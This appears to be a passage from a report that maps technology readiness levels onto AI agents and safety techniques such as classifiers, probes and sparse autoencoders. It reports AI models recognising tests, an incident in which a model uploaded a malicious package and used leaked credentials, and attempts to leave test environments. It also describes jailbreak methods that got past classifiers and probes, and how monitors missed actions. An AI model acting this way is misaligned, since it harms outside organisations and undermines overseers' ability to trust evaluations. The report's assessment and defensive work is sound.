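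Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a single index with four parts, each scored from 0 to 100. *Evaluation* covers the agent's behaviour in tests full of traps, such as requests designed to make it misuse a tool. *Context* covers the quality of its instructions, documents and tool descriptions. *Compliance* covers laws and company rules, and *governance* covers ownership, approval, monitoring and the ability to reverse a release. With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean:

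index = (evaluation × context × compliance × governance)^(1/4)

A low score reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, but sometimes only slightly. One healthcare agent in the paper scored 52 for evaluation and 92 or 93 on everything else, which gives an ordinary average of 82 and an index of 80. The index therefore also needs a cap. A critical safety failure, a prohibited use or missing evidence of compliance limits it to 64, one point below the threshold for release with caveats. Unlike in RAIL, missing evidence counts against the agent. The software also reports the uncapped figure, so that developers can see whether a blocked agent is improving.

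Unlike Sure and Guinard, Bousetouane ran an experiment. It used twelve set-ups, combining three language models of different strength, two fields (healthcare and finance) and either poor or good context. For each set-up, Bousetouane calculated the index from 25 conversational turns, then used 10 turns with different traps to decide whether the agent passed or failed. Eight agents failed and four passed, which gives 32 pairs of a failing and a passing agent. The failing agent had the lower index in 31 pairs, and the remaining pair tied. Counting the tie as half gives an AUC of 31.5 ÷ 32, or 0.98, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

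Bousetouane argues that behaviour in tests is not enough to judge readiness, and reports an AUC of only 0.80 for the evaluation score alone. The scores published in the same paper contradict that figure. Every agent that failed had an evaluation score of about 52 or lower, and every agent that passed had 96 or higher, so the evaluation score alone ranks all 32 pairs of passing and failing agents correctly, which is an AUC of 1. Adding the other three parts created the tie between the healthcare agent above and a finance agent that passed. Governance may still matter for problems that these traps could not provoke, such as an incident that nobody notices for a week, but this experiment does not support including it in the index.

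In a larger run of 10,000 turns, agents with poor context made mistakes on 66 per cent of turns, and those with good context on 18 per cent. The middle-strength model with good context failed on 0.5 per cent, while the strongest model with poor context failed on 49 per cent. The traps are deliberately hard, so these figures don't predict failure rates in ordinary use. But they suggest that a readiness rating should apply to the complete agent, including its instructions and tools, rather than to the model alone. They also give some support to Guinard's attention to prompts.

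Neither Sure nor Bousetouane compares an agent scale's ratings with what went wrong after release. Sure uses illustrative cases and proposes a trial on three to five agents, with planted faults such as outdated documents and missing approvals, but reports no results. The failures in Bousetouane's experiment came from the same testing tool that produced the index, and Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the tool. By contrast, Dubos and colleagues could compare NASA's ratings with how late the spacecraft were. An equivalent study would record many agents' ratings at release, leave those ratings unchanged, and count incidents over the following months.

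### One hospital assistant on three scales

Suppose a hospital is trying out an assistant that reads what patients report on arrival in the emergency department and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. A nurse accepts or changes every suggestion. The assistant is connected to the hospital's records and has run on live cases for three months, and engineers watch for changes in the data. The hospital has legal permission for the trial, but the regulator has not certified the assistant for general use. According to the trial report, the assistant did well overall, but very few of the patients in its data were children, and nobody has corrected for this. The day nurses have been trained, but the night nurses have only been given a leaflet.

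| Scale | Rating | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavin and colleagues | 8, in progress | It has passed the earlier reviews and is in live trials |
| Vasquez and colleagues | 4 | The report admits a serious gap in the data |
| Browne and Bailey | Not ready (no number) | Data and human readiness fall short |

On Lavin's scale, the assistant is doing level 8 work, and the shortage of children does not change that yet. The shortage should come up at the final review, when the panel goes through every requirement. If the hospital has promised a tool for all patients, the panel would probably send the project back to level 7 for more tests.

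On Vasquez's scale, the live pilot gives a starting score of 7, and the lack of certification would prevent a higher one. The data-quality model would then detect the sentence about children and probably cap the score at 4, as it did for the unbalanced tomato data. The untrained night nurses don't affect the score because none of the six subjects covers them.

They do matter to Browne and Bailey, who wrote for the military but whose criteria apply easily to a hospital. The assistant probably meets the governance criterion. Alignment is harder to judge because the hospital wants both short queues and no missed emergencies, and a tool that sends more people to the front of the queue misses fewer emergencies but makes other patients wait longer. The assessors cannot say whether the assistant is aligned with what the hospital wants until somebody decides how many false alarms are acceptable to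 avoid missing one heart attack.

The two ratings are consistent, because the 8 describes how far the project has come and the 4 describes its worst acknowledged gap. The hospital could raise the 4 to a 7 without changing the assistant, by declaring that it is for adults only. Vasquez and colleagues rate a project within its stated scope, so the gap concerning children would no longer count. The new rating would be fair only if the nurses actually stopped using the assistant for children.

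## What counts as a realistic test of an AI system, and how long its result lasts

From level 5 upwards, every readiness rating depends on a judgement that the test conditions were realistic enough. When the coastguard tests its cooler on a vibrating table, it assumes that engineers can list the important conditions in advance, that the cooler works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, that nobody is studying it to find a way to defeat it, and that the cooler that flies next year will be the same as the one on the table. These assumptions seem obvious for a cooler, but all four are doubtful for AI systems.

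### Conditions that nobody listed

The coastguard could list haze, fog and floating debris because people have long experience of flying over the sea. A language model accepts any text, so its conditions of use are whatever people type. Developers test it on a sample of requests and hope that real requests will be similar. Researchers call a difference between the test requests and the real ones *distribution shift*.

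*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examined how language models perform when real users' prompts shift after release, either over time or between groups of users or regions. The researchers trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts and studied 192 such shifts. Even moderate shifts went with large drops in performance, with an average loss of 73 per cent on the study's measure. The figure is probably a better guide to specialised models than to the largest general ones, which were trained on a much wider range of text. The drops were especially common between regions and between groups of users, so a successful pilot in one city's hospitals would be weak evidence about hospitals in another country. GAO similarly warns that a hardware technology can be mature in one environment and less mature in another.

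One unfamiliar input can disrupt all of an agent's later steps. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) contrasts agents with passive models, where an unfamiliar input affects only the response to it. An agent that misreads a request may choose the wrong tool, get a useless answer and plan its next step around that answer. The tools can also change or begin to return errors. Assessors would need to test combinations of these changes, which soon become too numerous to cover.

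### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, which a cooler tested outside its aircraft cannot do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in twelve models. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each record was. Because models respond differently to different wordings, the researchers chose for each model up to five questions that best brought out its ability. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where chance would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

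These scores partly reflect style. Every model that judged the records rated conversations written by one of Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than other models' conversations. The researchers also tested whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from whether they do so unprompted.

Developers study unprompted recognition by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts and counting how often it mentions being tested. Companies report these figures in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. Li and colleagues cite the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a significantly higher rate than in earlier models. But the rate depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*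 (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that mentions of being tested were extremely rare.

A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes this awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic looked for signs of suspicion in the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found them in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

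Whether a model recognises a test matters to an assessor only if recognition changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. The suspicion may not have caused the refusals, since an alarming request may prompt both. But the paper also cites experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with awareness changed the models' compliance with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition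 are separate abilities.

Some evaluators already distrust results from models that notice they are being tested. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results from tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative of real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator later declined to give a verdict on another model's alignment for the same reason.

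Evaluators can try to build tests that are harder for a model to recognise. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after the model under test had rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results, which would at least help assessors decide how much weight to give a test that finds no problems.

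### A simulation connected to the internet

A model that suspects a test may also behave worse, because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. This became a practical problem in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The testers told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left that access open.

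In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of which probably belonged to security companies that scan new uploads. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

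Anthropic first reported on the attacks on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It attributed them mainly to the models' belief that the targets were part of the simulation, because the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. By September the company thought the reasoning was biased. Researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about only 1 per cent.

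The researchers then replayed part of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to the upload, it wrote that its target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays without the stronger signs and 88 per cent with them. But it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. It abandoned the original upload route only when the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

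Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted targets. The system card for Mythos 5 had rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an older model. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated replicas of them, and the two models behaved very differently in one.

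| Model | Severely harmful act in a replica of the exercise | Attempt to leave a closed test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all the replicas, but in Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the closed environment more often. A model's ranking in one scenario does not reliably predict its ranking in another. The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

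A more basic weakness of the replicas is that a model may recognize them as fake. In every run of the exercise in which a model did serious harm, it had correctly written that something about the situation was fake. Such a run cannot show what the model would do if it believed that real people would suffer. This matters less for a test of skill, because a model that breaks into a faithful copy of a network has demonstrated the ability whether or not it believes the network is real.

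Testing restraint under real conditions is dangerous, however. An engineer can fly a prototype radio on a stand-in aircraft with little risk to others, but an equivalent test of a model that can attack computers needs a live network that other people use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there too. Before a model is released, assessors may therefore have to stop at level 6 when rating a claim that it will not misuse such abilities, as they do for equipment that has not yet been in space.

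The models in these incidents also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic found that the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Assessors need to specify whether a rating applies to the model alone or to the product with its safeguards.

### How many clean trials are enough

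Even a perfectly realistic test provides limited evidence if testers run it only a few times. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes all of *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

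Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If all 150 runs in Anthropic's replica of the exercise had been clean, the failure rate could still have been as high as 2 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

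The trials also have to be independent, but AI tests often reuse a few situations with small changes. The suite that Anthropic stopped trusting for Haiku 4.5 consisted of many variants of three scenarios. If a model handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the next one safely, so the second trial adds little information. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 100 scenarios, 300 trials of each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 970 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 0.3 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

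Attackers break the independence assumption more thoroughly, because they look at why one attempt failed and change the next one accordingly. Suppose a safeguard fails for 1 in 100,000 of the possible wordings of a forbidden request. Testers who try 30,000 wordings at random have a 74 per cent chance of finding no failures. But once an attacker finds a wording that works, they can reuse and share it, and the failure rate among attackers may rise from almost nothing to almost 100 per cent.

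The rule of three can therefore support a claim about ordinary users if the trials resemble their requests, but it cannot support one about attackers, however many trials the testers run. A claim about attackers requires determined attempts to defeat the safeguard, and assessors need to know how skilled the people making those attempts were, how long they spent, and whether they could learn from their failures.

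### How long a rating lasts

GAO's experts said a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on the type of technology and how quickly it evolves. Ratings of AI systems probably fall near the short end of that range. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and by September it was testing a successor, Mythos 5.1. A company that uses a model in its own product can also change the model's instructions, documents and tools at any time. In Bousetouane's experiment, the quality of this context affected an agent's error rate more than the strength of its model did.

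It can even be unclear which model a test has measured. Claude Fable 5 sometimes passes a request to the older Opus 4.8, and did so on about 8 per cent of tasks in one composite benchmark, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the benchmark, published a single score that combined both models' results. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Changing when the product switches models could alter its behaviour even if neither model changed.

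Small changes in training can also matter more than tests suggest. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with and without some exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less well behaved.

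Browne and Bailey warn that retraining or drift can make a system that was ready at deployment "un-ready" later. But if every change voided the whole rating, ratings would not last long. For hardware, GAO suggests a further assessment aimed at whatever changed. For AI, that could mean repeating the tests whose results the change might have affected.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
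|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Any behaviour may be different | All the tests |
| New instructions or documents | Error rates can depend heavily on them | Automated tests of the complete agent |
| A new tool or permission, such as internet access | The same mistake can do more damage | Tests of how the agent uses it, including when it fails |
| New groups of users, languages or regions | Their requests may differ from the test sample | Tests on a sample of their requests |
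| A newly published attack | Earlier testers did not try it | Attacks on every safeguard it might defeat |
| A new model behind an unchanged safeguard | The safeguard has to deal with different behaviour | Tests of the safeguard with the new model |

A safety technique's environment includes the model it guards, so the last row applies even when nobody has changed the safeguard. Anthropic ran one of its classifiers, which blocks dangerous actions by agents, on the records of three incidents. It would have blocked 66 per cent of the actions by one model, Mythos 5, and 55 per cent of those by another, Opus 4.7, but only 7 per cent of those by an internal research model. The models were attempting different things, so this is not a clean comparison, but a company that had tested the classifier only on Mythos 5 would have been far too confident in it. A separate monitor, which reviews records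 afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

New evidence can invalidate a rating even if the system hasn't changed. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after the incidents, rather than to anything new in the models.

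### Evidence from real use

Many of these problems come from imitating real use, and a developer can avoid them by observing real use instead. In a *staged release*, the developer gives the system to a small group, monitors what happens, and offers it to more people only if the results are good enough. The requests and consequences are real, as they cannot be in a laboratory, and this is close to what levels 7 to 9 have always required. Continued monitoring can also keep the rating up to date.

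Evidence accumulates faster when more people use the system. A popular chatbot may handle 30,000 conversations in minutes. If 200 patients a day use the hospital's assistant, it needs 150 days to reach the same number. By then its rating is about five months old, and the developer may have replaced the model. Hospitals could pool their results, but only if they all use the same version in similar conditions.

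The first users may also be unrepresentative, because a company will naturally choose customers it trusts. These customers are unlikely to attack the system, so a first stage without problems is little evidence of how the system would withstand attackers. Restricted access also keeps out independent testers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its records and staff for an investigation of the incidents.

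Staged release also depends on somebody noticing the failures. If monitors detect only a fraction *d* of them, a record with no detected failures supports a weaker limit:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

If a monitor catches one failure in ten, 30,000 uses with no detected failures provide only as much evidence as 3,000 uses in which every failure would have been caught. Developers rarely know *d*, the share of failures the monitor catches, but they can estimate it by planting known failures in the records and counting how many the monitor finds.

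A failure can go unnoticed even when a company searches its own records for it. Anthropic's first review missed one of the four incidents, which took place in January 2026, because the search left out some of the relevant transcripts. The company found the incident in August, while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

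## Judging whether an AI safety technique is ready to be relied on

Assessors can rate a safety technique's readiness only against a particular claim. A classifier that blocks most of one model's dangerous actions but few of another's, for example, has no single level of readiness. Each claim should name the harm, the model, the attacker, and the failure rate that people relying on the technique will tolerate.

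The claim "Our classifier stops jailbreaks" leaves out all four. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.) Assessors could test a more specific claim, such as that a person with a science degree but no weapons training has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting a given version of Claude to help with a biological weapon in 100 hours of trying. The claim should also limit how many harmless requests the technique may refuse, since a classifier could stop every attack by blocking everything. If the worry is that the model itself will misbehave, the claim should treat the model as the attacker.

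The tolerated failure rate is probably the hardest of these to settle. Most industries have standards that define when a product is safe enough, but Janků, Reddel and colleagues point out in *We have no science of safe AI* that one AI model can do many jobs with different stakes. They would base the standard on what a model is capable of rather than what its owner uses it for. Somebody still has to turn that standard into a number before a technique can pass or fail a test.

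### Nine levels for a safety technique

The table below matches each of the Pentagon's nine readiness levels to the evidence that would show a safety technique has reached it. It is this report's own illustration, and no agency or company has adopted it.

| Level | What the developers can show |
|---|---|
| 1 | A reason to think that some method could prevent the harm |
| 2 | A design on paper, with a claim that names the harm, model, attacker and tolerated failure rate |
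| 3 | A result on a small research model or a convenient dataset |
| 4 | A result on a current model, with checks that a random or trivial version would not score as well |
| 5 | The complete technique works on a current model with realistic inputs unlike its training data, including recorded attacks |
| 6 | Skilled attackers with time, a motive and the chance to learn from failure beat it no more often than the claim allows |
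| 7 | A near-final version also runs on real requests, at an acceptable cost in computing and false alarms |
| 8 | The released version meets the whole claim, including when outsiders test it |
| 9 | Sustained use, with a measured failure rate that stays within the claim as models and attacks change |

Level 6 is a big step for any technique that guards against misuse, because it requires testing against skilled attackers who adapt to the defence. Developers can reach level 5 by testing against a fixed set of attacks. Running a technique on real traffic does not bring it to level 7 if no skilled attacker has tried to beat it, and years of use do not bring it to level 9 unless somebody measures how many attacks it misses.

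### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built against *universal* jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous subject. The team cared much less about attacks that extract one fact, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of example conversations from the list, and the team trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as it is being written and can cut it off partway.

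Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and the best attack got six at full detail. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but it had exploited a bug that let through up to 128 tokens, or pieces of words, after the prototype's classifier had triggered.

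According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing. The team therefore trained classifiers that needed less computing and focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers raised refusals of real requests by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing needed by 23.7 per cent.

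The thousands of hours and the 0.38 points come from different systems. Skilled people spent those hours attacking the prototype, which was too impractical to release. The 0.38 points was measured on its cheaper replacement, which was practical but had been tested only against automated attacks. The prototype was at about level 6 and the replacement at about level 5.

In May 2025 Anthropic put classifiers of this kind on a released model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) comes close to stating a full claim. The attackers are individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The harm is significant help with weapons of mass destruction, although the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The claim excludes jailbreaks that are not universal and single facts that are commonly available. It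 lacks a failure rate. Anthropic's standard was that the model should be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, so an assessor has no number to test.

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be perfect. In a trial before the launch, attackers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic fixed. It planned to keep paying people to report new ones, to watch public forums and black markets for others, and to strengthen the classifiers against each one within days or weeks.

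Further testing soon found universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found 13 high-risk flaws in a version of the two-classifier design that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. A flaw counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Some attackers hid a request among harmless material, while others had the model disguise its answer so a classifier reading only the answer found nothing to block.

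Such attacks also make the model less useful. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent normally, 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under another. An attacker may therefore get poor advice, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that lowers the model's performance even less.

The team tried three new designs. All of them judge an answer alongside the question that prompted it.

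| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

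The last design, meant for everyday use, has a first stage that uses very little compute. It monitors the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the design. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak.

The saving in computing is large and well supported. The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. If the last design were no better than the first, testers would have expected 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding one or none by luck would then be

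*e*^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent, and the results cannot separate it from the two middle designs at all. Even this calculation treats the attempts as independent, which attackers' attempts are not. Between campaigns, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, altered the rewards and changed the model behind the classifiers. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears as well. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 reported in 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent.

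Anthropic never gave a failure rate for the last design, so an assessor judging whether it is ready has to complete the claim about what it can withstand. Suppose the claim is that a person with basic scientific training, working alone, will not find a universal jailbreak within a few weeks. The evidence that the design has reached level 7 is then good. People with a financial motive spent the equivalent of about 43 working weeks without finding a universal jailbreak, and the system ran on a month of real traffic with known running costs and few refusals.

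The case against a higher rating is that novices can copy an attack that an expert has published or sold, so the classifiers have to withstand experts too. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the paid trial of the design with a small and a larger classifier, but experts outside the trial did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and it has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested. Once an attack is spreading, how much protection remains depends on how quickly Anthropic can find and block it. A rating of 7 seems fair for the claim that the classifiers slow novices down, but the claim that they stop experts would rate 5 at most.

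Later models also use classifiers against cyberattacks, and this use needs its own rating because the harm is different. Claude Fable 5 passes requests that trigger these classifiers to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic says the two models perform about equally well on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which it expects will block some harmless work. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 when it published the system card.

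### Probes that read a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict, for example, whether the user is asking for help with a crime. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

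Researchers began using probes around 2016 to find out what information a network holds at each stage of processing. By 2025 they were testing them as alarms. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2, a small open model. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The results looked excellent, with an AUC above 0.999. On that evidence, a probe for harmful requests had reached level 4 and perhaps level 5.

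In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) then tried to make probes work in a Google product. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from the questions defenders and ordinary programmers ask. They trained most of their probes only on short inputs and tested them on the kinds of input a released product receives.

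| Attacks missed | Simple linear probe | Older "attention" probe | Preferred new probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Very long inputs | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten to escape notice | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |

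The model, the subject and the details of the probes all differ from the Gemma experiment, so the near-perfect score and the 99 per cent do not contradict each other. But a company that had read only the first result would have badly overestimated how well a simple probe would perform in its product.

The long inputs were mostly hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code with a harmful request somewhere inside. The simple probe scores every token and averages the scores, so one harmful sentence barely changes the result. A probe that used the highest-scoring tokens instead caught every attack in the long inputs, but also flagged 44 per cent of harmless ones. The preferred probe takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest, which cut false alarms on long inputs to about 1 per cent. Training on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

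The preferred probe missed 42 per cent of the attacks in which a Gemini model had rewritten the request as a story containing it. These attacks were automated, with one try at each request, so a skilled person who could see which attempts got through might succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

Their probes work better when combined with a language model. In a *cascade*, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the language model. One cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. In measuring error, the team chose to weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Someone more worried about attacks would choose a different threshold, and possibly a different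 probe.

Google has since drawn on these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. This deployment may justify level 7 for a modest claim, that the probe can flag ordinary requests for help with cyberattacks using little compute, so that a stronger system can examine them. An assessor would still want to know how many attacks the probe misses in real use, and the paper gives only test results. For the claim that a probe alone stops a determined attacker, the rating should stay at 5, because the probe failed the test at level 6 and deployment to millions of users does not make up for that.

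### Sparse autoencoders, a rating that should fall

A probe can detect harmful intent without showing which concepts the model is using. *Sparse autoencoders* were meant to show this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could recognise, such as danger or flattery, which might let them see what a model was doing and notice if it was deceiving them.

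Many features look meaningful, and researchers had found them in current models, so an optimist at the start of 2025 could have rated the method at level 4 as a way of detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues tested whether it helped with a practical task that can be defined without mentioning autoencoders, the same one at which linear probes did so well. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

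In March 2025 they reported the opposite. A detector that used only the best single feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the linear probe stayed close to perfect. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's version of the activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the originals, so the autoencoder seems to have lost useful information.

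Smith and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their result. "Harmful intent" may be too vague for any small set of concepts to capture. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, which had helped to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such clues, which a linear probe would presumably have learned too. They also mention work at Anthropic that found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biological misuse.

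Other tests were mostly discouraging. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods matched autoencoders even at spotting poor data and misleading clues, though they did not rule out other uses for autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that autoencoders repeatedly seemed to help, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong simple alternative.

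Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which they had fixed either the features' directions or the pattern of their activity at random values.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features look | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
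| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Researchers had used scores like these as evidence that the features are real, but the scores are nearly the same for a trained autoencoder and one that is partly random. This does not prove that trained features are meaningless.

The rating for detecting harmful requests should therefore drop from 4 to 3, because level 4 requires evidence that a random version would not do as well, and that evidence is now in doubt. Losing to linear probes does not affect the rating, since a readiness level does not measure performance. The lower rating would reflect proper testing rather than a decline in the technology, as it did for the weather satellite component whose rating turned out to be too high.

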